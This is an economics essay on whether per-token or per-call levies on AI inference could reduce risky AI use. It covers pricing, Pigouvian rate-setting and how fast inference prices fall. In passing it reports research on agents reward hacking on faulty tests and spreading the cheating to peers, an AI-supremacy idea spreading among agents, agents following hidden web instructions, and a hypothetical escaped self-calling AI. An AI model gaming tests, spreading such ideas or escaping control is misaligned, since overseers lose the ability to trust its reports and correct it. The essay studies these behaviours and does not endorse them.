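# Inference pricing and per-query levies as levers on risky AI usage

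## How AI use is priced, and the idea of taxing automated use

Inference is running a trained AI model to get an output, as opposed to training it. Each run uses computing power, which costs money. Companies that sell inference recover most of that money by charging for each token, a unit of text that language models read and write, roughly a short word or part of one. A levy on inference would add a tax to that charge. Besides raising revenue, the levy might lead people to use AI less in ways that endanger others, because tokens would be more expensive. The idea dates from the spring of 2023, and lawmakers have since drafted bills to tax tokens. Whether such a tax could reduce any danger depends a good deal on what buyers of AI pay for and whom they pay.

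### What a token costs

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, charges separate rates for input tokens (the text the customer sends), output tokens (the text the model writes) and cached input tokens (text the customer sends again after the company has already processed and stored it). Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, attribute the different rates to the computing involved. A model processes a prompt in a single pass but produces its answer one token at a time, and reading from the cache avoids most of the processing. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

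In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed these prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |

Price also depends on speed. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service.

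These prices are metered, so each additional token costs money. Software developers usually buy this way, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Many other users have a flat-rate plan, with a fixed monthly fee and no charge for additional tokens up to some limit. The same model can be sold both ways. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model in the table, launched at $10 and $50 per million tokens through the API. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor that tracks these prices, notes that subscribers to several ChatGPT plans pay nothing extra for it, up to a weekly or monthly message cap. If a government taxed each token, flat-rate users would notice only once the provider raised the fee or tightened the cap.

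### Who sells to whom

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models. Hosting companies run the models for customers. They include large cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and specialists such as Together AI and Groq. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter connect customers to these hosts and offer hundreds of models through one account. Some firms do more than one of these jobs.

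The number of hosts competing to sell a model depends mainly on whether its developer has published the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, but only the developer and hosts with a licence can offer a closed one. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models on OpenRouter in late 2025 had a single seller, whereas 14 open-weight models had at least ten sellers each. The number of hosts had grown from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly through newcomers serving open-weight models. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

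The price and quality of an open-weight model can vary with the company hosting it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open-weight models at competing hosts and found sharp differences in price, speed and correctness between copies of the same model. One host's copy did almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning.

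A levy would be easier to collect on closed models than on open-weight ones. Only ten developers made all the closed models on OpenRouter in December 2025, while a levy on open-weight models would have to reach dozens of hosts, plus anyone running downloaded weights on a private machine. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and put the open-weight share at about a third in late 2025. By mid-2026 it had reached 69.1%, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who switch models easily, so they have probably moved to open models sooner than other users. Tunguz adds that open models still account for only a fraction of all inference.

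OpenRouter already charges something a bit like a token tax, a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that the marketplace handles about 250 trillion tokens a month, so a fee of this size has evidently not driven customers away. But customers get a service for the fee, so this is a poor test of how they would respond to a 5% tax. Sacra also estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token has fallen by about 60%, because the same percentage now applies to cheaper tokens. A percentage tax would likewise raise less per token as prices fell.

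### Agents and unattended runs

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. It might run some code, read the error message, change the code and run it again. In an unattended run, an agent works in a loop for a long time with no person checking each step. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes the most autonomous form of this practice, in which one agent turns a backlog or a schedule into continuous work for other agents and the person in charge steps in only when something fails.

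At each step, an agent program typically sends the model the whole history so far, and the model adds only a little to it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a step with 100,000 tokens of history and 1,000 tokens of new output costs 84 cents if the history is billed as fresh input, with 80 cents for the history and 4 cents for the output. If the history is in the cache, it costs 4 cents, and the whole step costs 8 cents. A thousand such steps then cost about $80 instead of $840, leaving aside a smaller charge for storing the new text. Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, so it would cut a tax on the amount billed by about 90% but leave a tax per token unchanged.

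The best public figures on how much current AI use is unattended come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. New users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls through the API, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

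Those last two figures are reassuring, but Claude itself did the classifying, from single actions out of context, and the sample predates much longer runs. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 as a model that can do engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents (agents directed by another agent).

### Three kinds of risky use

Most AI use harms nobody, whether or not a person is supervising it. Risky use is use that can harm people other than the buyer. It can be divided into three kinds, because money plays a different role in each.

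People who deliberately misuse AI want to cause harm or want something that requires it, such as breaking into a computer system, making sexual images of a real person, or developing a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) cites a largely automated set of cyberattacks that Anthropic traced to misuse of its own model in 2025. For such users, the token bill is a business expense to weigh against the gain or damage they expect.

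Careless unattended runs can cause harm that nobody intends, as when an agent deletes the wrong files, floods a service with requests, or follows hidden instructions from a web page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, classes such failures as malfunctions, separately from malicious use. It explains that agents make these failures worse because they act on their own, which gives people less chance to intervene before the damage happens. The user in these cases is weighing the token bill against convenience, and may well not think about the danger at all.

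Another worry is that automated AI research will advance capabilities faster than anyone can check them. Developers use AI systems to build and test the next systems, and Casper and colleagues note that developers now automate major parts of safety work and oversight too. Some of this research runs on purchased tokens. Anthropic, for example, advertises Fable 5.2 for loops that try a change to a machine-learning system, measure the result and improve on it. But a tax on sales would not apply when a leading developer runs its own model on its own computers, because it makes no sale.

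### Slesinsky's proposal

Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on each API call (a request to a model), whatever its length, in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen published it on the blog Marginal Revolution in April 2023 as *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*. GPT-4 was a month old at the time, and hobbyists were using programs such as AutoGPT to run it in loops, letting the model set its own next task.

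The argument is that a chatbot is fairly safe because the model does nothing between messages, and the person can take as long as they like to reply or close the window if they dislike where the conversation is going. A model in "fully automatic mode" lacks these safeguards. Slesinsky compared the tax to a Tobin tax, a small charge on every currency exchange. A tourist hardly notices a Tobin tax, while a trader who moves in and out of a currency all day pays it repeatedly. Someone chatting with a model makes perhaps a few dozen calls a day, and an automated loop makes thousands. At one cent a call, the thousand-step run described earlier would owe $10 in tax on top of its $80 cost, and the chat user would owe well under a dollar a day.

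Slesinsky did not think the tax was necessary yet, because a GPT-4 call cost several cents and that price already had the effect the tax was meant to have. But tax policy takes a long time to make, and Slesinsky worried about what would happen once costs dropped. The forecast of falling costs has turned out half right. The best models still cost several cents for a step of agent work, though each step now covers far more text, while models as capable as the GPT-4 of 2023 have become extremely cheap.

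The email also proposed a minimum reaction time. If models react to one another much faster than people can follow, they might set off something like a flash crash, the sudden collapse that automated trading can cause in a financial market. A forced delay at the API would give people time to notice. OpenAI's surcharge for speed gives users a mild incentive to accept slower responses, but its discount for requests that can wait works against human oversight by making unattended runs less expensive.

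### Would a dangerous system stop to pay?

In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the tax is a bad idea, mainly because no one could usefully enforce it against a dangerous AI that has started calling itself over and over. If the AI is buying from a company, that company will already cut it off when the money runs out. If it has escaped onto other machines, no tax authority can find it, and enforcement would take far longer than the emergency would last.

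It is hard to dispute that a system already outside human control would be indifferent to taxes, but this does not apply to risks that begin with a human decision. A careless unattended run begins with a person who has a payment card and decides whether to start the run and how long to leave it going. A levy would work, if it works at all, by deterring people from starting some of these runs. Its effect on deliberate misuse would depend on how large it is compared with what the misuser hopes to gain, and on whether the misuser is paying with their own money. As for automated research, a large AI developer has accountants and a registered address, and can certainly be made to pay. The difficulty is that a developer using its own model makes no sale to tax, which Mowshowitz raised as a separate problem of internal use.

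Mowshowitz's more serious challenge to the proposal concerns ordinary runaway loops. He argued that a tax high enough to discourage them would be prohibitive, because API calls are rarely the main cost of such a project; proper setup and the risks involved cost more. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but setup has since become much easier because coding agents now come with ready-made commands for looping, scheduling and working in the background, as Osmani's list of them shows. If tokens now make up more of the total cost, a levy on them should discourage these loops more than it would have then, though the size of the difference would need to be measured.

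Mowshowitz also objected to taxing calls in particular, predicting that users would pack more into each call, use the most powerful model available so that every call was worth its tax, or move the loop inside the call. Something like the last of these has happened without any tax. Models that reason at length before answering do in one call what used to take several, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that such models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. A tax per call would now miss much of the idle "thinking" that Slesinsky wanted to discourage. A tax per token would cover it, and would be closer to a charge in proportion to computing, which Mowshowitz preferred for any tax on use. Mowshowitz's first choice, however, was to target the training of very large models instead of use.

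### From a levy to less harm

A levy on tokens improves safety only if four conditions hold. First, it must raise the price users face, which it may not do under a flat-rate plan, or for long if token prices keep falling. Second, the higher price must reduce use. Third, the reduction must include risky use, not just harmless use by students and small firms. Fourth, the people who cut back must not switch to an untaxed supply, such as a host abroad or a downloaded model.

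These conditions multiply. In an invented example, a levy raises prices by 10% and average use falls by 10%. If risky users are half as sensitive to price as the average buyer, their use falls by 5%. If two-fifths of the tokens they give up reappear at an untaxed host, the net reduction is 3%. If any one of the factors is zero, the levy doesn't reduce risky use at all. It can even increase risk if users who move to an untaxed host also escape the monitoring and safeguards of their previous one.

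## What a corrective tax must do, and why one rate suits mixed uses badly

Even if a levy met all four conditions, the government would have to choose a rate. The standard answer in economics is to set the tax equal to the external harm of one more unit, meaning the harm to people other than the buyer and seller. Economists call this a Pigouvian levy and usually trace it to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which discussed harms, such as factory smoke, that a business imposes on others without paying for them. Medema (2020), in *Exceptional and Unimportant*, challenges the usual account of an unbroken tradition since Pigou.

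### Why the tax should equal the harm

Suppose a million tokens cost a provider $1 to supply and sell for $1. A customer keeps buying as long as the next million is worth at least $1 to them. Now suppose each million this customer uses also does $3 of harm to strangers. The full cost is then $4, so any purchase the customer values at between $1 and $4 does more harm than good. A levy of $3 per million tokens stops exactly those purchases. Purchases worth more than $4 to the customer continue, and by this reasoning they should, because the customer gains more than everyone else loses.

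The levy is meant to reflect only harm to people other than the customer, such as when an agent deletes somebody else's files. If the agent deletes the customer's own files, the customer bears the loss and so already has a reason to be careful.

The rule is easiest to apply when every unit does about the same harm. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, describe Pigouvian taxes of this sort on data centres' electricity, carbon emissions or the number of computations a company runs. Writing a phishing email takes roughly as much electricity as writing a birthday poem of the same length, so a single rate could suit both if the tax is meant to address the harm from electricity use. If it is meant to address phishing, a single rate will be far too low for the email and too high for the poem.

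### The best single rate

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out how to set a single corrective price for people who cause different amounts of harm. The paper is about congestion, but the reasoning also applies to tokens.

Imagine raising the levy by one cent. Some purchases stop in every group of users. A purchase that stops was worth only just the price plus the levy to its buyer, and it cost the price to supply, so stopping it destroys value equal to the levy, t. It also spares other people the harm, h. The extra cent is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents across all groups exceeds the value it destroys, and the best rate is the one at which the two are equal. If s is the number of units that a group gives up for each extra dollar of price, and Σ means adding up over the groups, then t × Σs = Σ(h × s), or

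t = Σ(h × s) / Σs

The best single rate is an average of the harms, weighted by how strongly each group responds to price. A group that does great harm but barely responds to price has little influence on the rate, because raising the rate would hardly change what it does. In the best case, only the harmful users respond. The levy can then equal the full harm they do, and no harmless use is lost because harmless users pay the levy without changing their behaviour.

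### A worked example

In a less favorable case, with invented numbers, tokens cost $1 per million. Harmless users buy 990 million tokens and have a price elasticity of 1.1, so their use falls by about 1.1% when the price rises by 1%. Misusers buy 10 million tokens, have an elasticity of 0.1, and cause $500 of harm per million tokens.

For each extra dollar of price, harmless users would give up 990 × 1.1 = 1,089 units and misusers would give up 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit. The formula gives a levy of 500 × 1 / 1,090, or about $0.46. If each elasticity stays constant, this levy cuts harmless use by about 34% and misuse by less than 4%.

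The $0.46 is a first approximation, because it is based on how users respond to price changes at the untaxed level. As the price rises, the harmless users most ready to leave go first, so each further cent drives out fewer of them. Allowing for this raises the best rate to about $0.85, which cuts harmless use by half and misuse by 6%.

The same levy looks quite different if the harmful group consists of careless users with an elasticity of 2, people who left an agent running because it was cheap. A levy of $0.46 would cut their use by about 53%. This table shows how each group would respond to a range of rates:

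| Levy per million tokens | Harmless use (elasticity 1.1) | Deliberate misuse (0.1) | Careless use (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.46 | −34% | −4% | −53% |
| $0.85 | −49% | −6% | −71% |
| $2.77 | −77% | −12% | −93% |
| $5.00 | −86% | −16% | −97% |

If careless users did all the harm, the best rate would be about $2.77, more than three times the best rate against misusers, even though the harm per unit is the same. In the last row, the government ignores how users respond to the levy and sets it at the average harm, $5 per unit. This would eliminate most harmless use but leave five-sixths of the deliberate misuse.

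The best single rate, $0.85, prevents about $297 of the $5,000 of harm from misuse, but it costs harmless users about $162 in lost value, beyond what they pay in tax. The net gain is about $135, roughly 7% of the $2,020 that a levy of $500 per unit on the misusers alone would gain. Even that perfectly targeted levy would leave over half the misuse in place, which suggests that price is a poor tool against people this determined.

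Either of two ordinary facts could remove the case for a levy in this example. The first is that AI use can benefit outsiders, as when a volunteer uses a model to find and fix security holes in free software. If each harmless unit did 46 cents' worth of good to other people, the best levy would be zero. It would also be zero if 46 cents of the $1 price were already profit, because that margin would discourage use as much as the levy was supposed to. Slesinsky thought in 2023 that the price of GPT-4 was already having the effect intended for the tax. By Pigouvian reasoning, only the profit margin could have that effect, since the rest of the price pays for computers and electricity that the user uses up.

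Diamond's formula also assumes that one person's use does not depend on anyone else's. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes on Diamond's paper, gives an example with two drivers in which this assumption fails. One driver responds strongly to the toll, while the other mostly dislikes traffic. When the price of driving rises by 10%, the first drives about 17% less, and the second drives about 16% more because the road is emptier. The best toll here is zero, even though each driver harms the other. Something similar could happen with AI when computing capacity is short. A levy that drove harmless customers away would free capacity, and a provider might fill it by loosening usage caps or cutting its pre-tax price, which would help the misusers who stayed.

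### How well fuel taxes do

Fuel taxes offer a real test of the formula because the tax per gallon is the same for all cars, but the pollution per gallon varies widely. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, used roughly 120 million records from California's emissions tests, which include each car's mileage and exhaust emissions. They matched these records to fuel prices and estimated how much less people drove when prices rose.

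Owners of dirty cars responded most to fuel prices. Among the quarter of cars that emitted the most nitrogen oxides, driving fell by 0.29% for each 1% rise in the fuel price, while among the cleanest quarter it rose very slightly. This is partly because people with low incomes tend to own dirtier cars and watch the fuel price more closely. Some households with two cars also switch to the cleaner one. As a result, the best single tax was about 50% higher than a tax set at the average harm, the opposite of what happens in the example with misusers.

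So fuel is a favourable case, yet Knittel and Sandler estimated that even the best single rate would remove only about 30% of the economic loss from the pollution. The journal version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (2018), also puts the share at less than a third. In the 2013 model, the share of the loss that a single rate leaves in place depends on how widely harm varies between cars. The standard deviation of emissions was roughly one to three times the average. In the invented token market, the standard deviation of harm is ten times the average, because 1% of the tokens do all the harm.

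In their simulations, letting each county set its own fuel tax removed less than 5 percentage points more of the loss. Scrapping the dirtiest tenth of cars removed another 14 points, and the largest gains came from varying the tax by type of car, especially by age. Sorting users by something that predicts harm would presumably also improve an AI levy more than fine adjustments to a single rate would.

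Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, show that under certain conditions, the share of an ideal tax's benefit that an imperfect tax can achieve equals the R² from a regression of the true harm on whatever the government is able to tax. This R² is the share of the variation in harm that the taxed quantity explains. The main condition is that close substitutes must not tend to have similar errors in their tax rates. For car models, official fuel economy explained only 29% of the variation in lifetime carbon emissions, because some models stay on the road for much longer than others. Policies based only on fuel economy therefore achieve about 29% of the possible benefit.

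The same calculation for AI would compare the harm from each run with the number of tokens it used. If a few runs do nearly all the harm, and thousands of harmless runs use at least as many tokens, the R² will be close to zero.

### Does harm grow with tokens?

There is reason to expect some connection between usage and harm, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to do damage and attackers can get more out of a model by spending more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens for each of a set of hacking tasks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

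It gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If success rises logarithmically between those two budgets, each doubling adds about 5 percentage points. Each extra million tokens therefore adds about 2.7 percentage points between 2 and 4 million, but only about 0.2 between 25 and 50 million. A levy proportional to the added danger would charge about twelve times as much per token in the first range as in the second, which is a problem if the aim is to discourage long runs in particular.

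But an average over many tasks hides thresholds within single tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. In an attack like this, most of the tokens do no damage until the last few complete it, and a levy of $0.46 per million tokens would add about $14 to the cost of a 30-million-token attempt. The relationship between tokens and capability also changes with each generation of models. Given 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and given 50 million, it could do tasks that take about four hours. Older models gained less from the same increase, so a government that had matched its rate to them would soon have to revise it.

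Harm can also depend on how agents are connected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to cheat. They could report the faulty test or write code that produced the wrong answer it expected.

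Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. The comparison exaggerates the teammate's effect a little, because the teams' instructions also mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and that sentence alone led many single agents to cheat. But in an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

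Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. All these agents ran the same model on the same kind of problem, with the same action limit. A per-token levy would have charged them the same rate whether or not they had a cheating neighbour.

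The choice of model mattered at least as much. Nearly all these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and when Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating on a coding test is also different from harming outsiders, and it did not always last. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Vaid's results are good evidence that an agent's surroundings can greatly change how much it misbehaves per token, but they are little help in estimating how much real damage would follow.

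Other experiments show similar patterns in different behaviour. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, planted self-spreading ideas in one member of a six-agent coding team. The ideas spread far less when that agent could message only one colleague than when it could message all of them. A doctrine of AI supremacy took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding agents can also change group behaviour abruptly. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents tried to agree on one of two words. Larger groups were more likely to settle on a particular word, and above a certain size they always did. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A word game has trivial stakes, but if harmful conventions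 form in the same way, adding one more agent could do no harm or a great deal.

Some tokens reduce harm. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 with two warnings. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Warnings take very few tokens, but having a second agent review the first one's work can take many, and a levy would make that review more expensive along with everything else. A careless user trying to cut the bill might well drop the reviewer first.

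### What else a levy could pay for

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give two reasons to tax AI besides correcting harm: to compensate people who lose out because of AI, such as displaced workers, and to pay for regulators. They say a corrective rate should come close to the activity's external harm, though a uniform rate may have to serve as a second-best approximation where harm varies. A levy that pays for oversight only has to raise enough money to do so, and they would set it no higher than that requires.

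The rate could be very low. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 US budget provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI standards and testing. A levy of one cent per million tokens on OpenRouter's traffic alone would raise about $30 million a year at the volume Sacra estimates, if use did not fall. It would add about an eighth of 1% to the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's input tokens.

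In the invented market, the revenue might well do more good than the higher price. A levy of $0.46 prevents about $185 of harm from misusers and raises about $304. If an agency spent the $304 on catching misusers, it would only have to prevent about 4% of the remaining harm to match the effect of the higher price. Raising revenue and reducing harm do conflict, though, because a levy raises the most money from people who keep buying and reduces harm the most when harmful users stop.

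Faivre and Cen support AI taxes in general but see several problems with taxing tokens. Such a tax would miss most of the work of training new models, and it might push more companies into untaxed internal use. They also worry that companies will treat any tax as a fee for continuing to cause harm, which is especially troubling when the damage is irreversible. To address the risk that very large models lead to a catastrophe, they suggest taxing unusually high profits instead, though they acknowledge that this would not put a price on any particular harmful act. They doubt that a tax is appropriate at all for privacy loss and discrimination, since a price might suggest that some amount of violation is acceptable.

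Their case for using taxes to fund oversight is stronger, partly because it has a precedent. In the United States, fees on tobacco companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco. The Senate can also pass major tax bills by a simple majority, but often needs a supermajority for other AI laws. But unless the law reserves the revenue for oversight, legislators can spend it on something else.

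## How fast inference prices fall, and how soon they cancel a levy

A levy keeps AI more expensive than it was before only until the underlying price has fallen by as much as the levy added. Estimates of how fast prices fall depend on which price is measured. In Demirer and colleagues' study, the lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of capability fell a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers pay across all the models they use hardly fell during 2025. The list price of the newest models is a third measure, distinct from both.

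Which price matters depends on the user. Someone who wants a model for a particular harmful job can buy the cheapest one that is good enough for it. A company automating its AI research probably wants the best model on sale, so the list prices of top models matter most. For ordinary customers, including careless ones, the average price is the best guide.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

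Demirer and colleagues grouped the models on OpenRouter by their score on a composite of eight benchmarks and tracked the lowest input price in each group. For models in GPT-4's class, that price fell 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold per year. For models in the class of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it fell at least as fast, and possibly faster.

Other estimates are lower but still large. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is a fall of about 19-fold per year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the cost of equal quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, which is about sixfold per year.

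A model that matches GPT-4 on benchmarks may still be worse at long or unusual tasks, and the cheapest host may run it badly, as He and colleagues found for open-weight models. So the price of reliable capability has probably fallen more slowly than the thousandfold figure implies. A tenfold fall per year is a reasonable round estimate.

Du attributes almost all of the fall to better software and model design, and almost none to better chips. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is designed to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But Du credits software with whatever the other measured inputs don't explain, so the estimate may include shrinking profit margins. Margins can shrink fast. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1 in late 2024, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling a rival reasoning model, R1, for $0.55.

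### The list prices of the newest models

Prices for the top models have fallen much more slowly. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, and GPT-6.2 Astra launched at $8 on November 17, 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). That is a fall of about 30% per year, though far from a steady one, since OpenAI also sold o1-pro at $150 in between.

Du fitted a curve of steady decline to prices in each of three tiers. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones. For flagship models the fitted half-life was 3.59 years, but the curve explained only 3% of the variation in price, so it is nearly useless for prediction. Du also sorted the models partly by price, with flagships starting at $5 per million input tokens. A flagship whose price fell below that would drop out of its tier, which hides some of the decline.

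During 2025, developers of closed models rarely changed prices after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, closed models had a 0.9% chance of a price change in a given week, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New versions usually launched at about the same price as the ones they replaced.

That stability ended in 2026. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, the news site Forkast reported. In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. The next table shows some later changes, in dollars per million tokens of input and output. The prices come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* and the cost-tracking company CloudZero.

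| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 / 50 | 8 / 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, from December 1, 2026 | 2 / 10 | 4 / 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 1, 2027 | 0.75 / 3.75 | 1.50 / 7.50 |

The two Google increases happened because promotions ended. Prices can also rise when a developer adds a more expensive model above its existing range. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*. For a customer who always buys Anthropic's best publicly available model, that raised the price per token as much as a 100% levy would. A 10% levy on the newest models would be hard to notice next to changes of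 this size.

### The average price paid

On OpenRouter, the average price barely moved in 2025. Demirer and colleagues put it at about $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens, before any discount for cached tokens. Each level of capability got much cheaper, but customers kept moving to better models. Weighted by tokens, the median benchmark score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

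Ramp, which manages business spending, can see what its corporate clients pay for AI. Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* (2025) reports that the average price they paid fell from $10 to $2.50 per million tokens in the year to March 2025.

Average inference prices fell in 2026 on several measures. Silicon Data, which publishes AI price benchmarks, calculates a daily average weighted by usage. It peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and had fallen 54% by October, according to Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*. Ramp's index, which covers business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48% from a peak of $1.22 in late February. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* stood at $0.65 on November 21, 69% below its peak. At that rate, prices would fall about tenfold in a year.

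But measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that gives developers access to many models, found that its customers' average price rose almost 20% in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6% in July, which left it slightly above its April level. Ramp's own figures for the spring are hard to reconcile. In September it reported that the year's peak was $1.15, in March, but a separate Ramp table gives an average of only $0.72 for April. The exact levels are uncertain, but the drop since the summer is clear. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports a further 39% fall between October and November.

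### Why the average fell in 2026

The average price falls partly because developers cut their prices. But it can also fall when no price changes. Suppose customers buy half their tokens at $4 per million and half at $0.40, for an average of $2.20. If they then buy only a third of their tokens at $4 and the rest at $0.40, the average drops to $1.60.

Customers have been making this kind of switch. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to 45% in September, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. According to Ramp figures in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), the average price of OpenAI's tokens fell 38%, to 48 cents per million, between the start of August and early September, and the average price of Anthropic's fell 22%, to 90 cents.

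Caching also lowers the average price per token. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that long agent sessions bring the average down because much of their input is cached. In the example agent step with 100,000 tokens of history, GPT-6.2 Astra costs an average of $8.32 per million tokens without caching and $0.79 with it. Caching helps explain why businesses paid only about $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in Ramp's April table, although its list price was $5 for input and $25 for output.

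Analysts disagree about whether open-weight models, which are much cheaper than closed ones, are also responsible. Steve Hou of Silicon Data says that customers are moving from frontier models to open ones. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use open-source models, and concluded that these models are not driving the trend. They probably disagree largely because they use different data. Silicon Data draws on services that route requests among many models and let customers switch easily. Ramp's price index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer who leaves for an open model doesn't lower it directly, though the threat of leaving may push both companies to cut prices.

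Prices may not keep falling this fast. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices plunged while the cost of renting AI chips rose, and attributes the drop partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can't sell at a loss forever, and once most of an agent's input is cached, further caching saves little. Better software can keep making each level of capability cheaper, but the average price would then depend on whether customers kept the savings or spent them on better models, as they did in 2025.

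### How long a percentage levy delays a price

A percentage levy multiplies the price by 1 + r, where r is the rate. Suppose that the untaxed price falls by a factor of d each year, so that after t years it is P/dᵗ, where P is the starting price. A buyer who pays the levy is back to paying P when

P × (1 + r) / dᵗ = P

which gives

t = ln(1 + r) / ln(d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The same delay applies to every later price. If the levy delays the return to today's price by 15 days, it also delays the arrival of a price half as high by 15 days. The table gives the delay for several rates of decline.

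| Yearly fall in price | 10% levy | 50% levy | 100% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43-fold (OpenAI's top list price since GPT-4) | 97 days | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 2-fold | 50 days | 214 days | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 64 days | 110 days |
| 32-fold (cheapest model in GPT-4's class) | 10 days | 43 days | 73 days |

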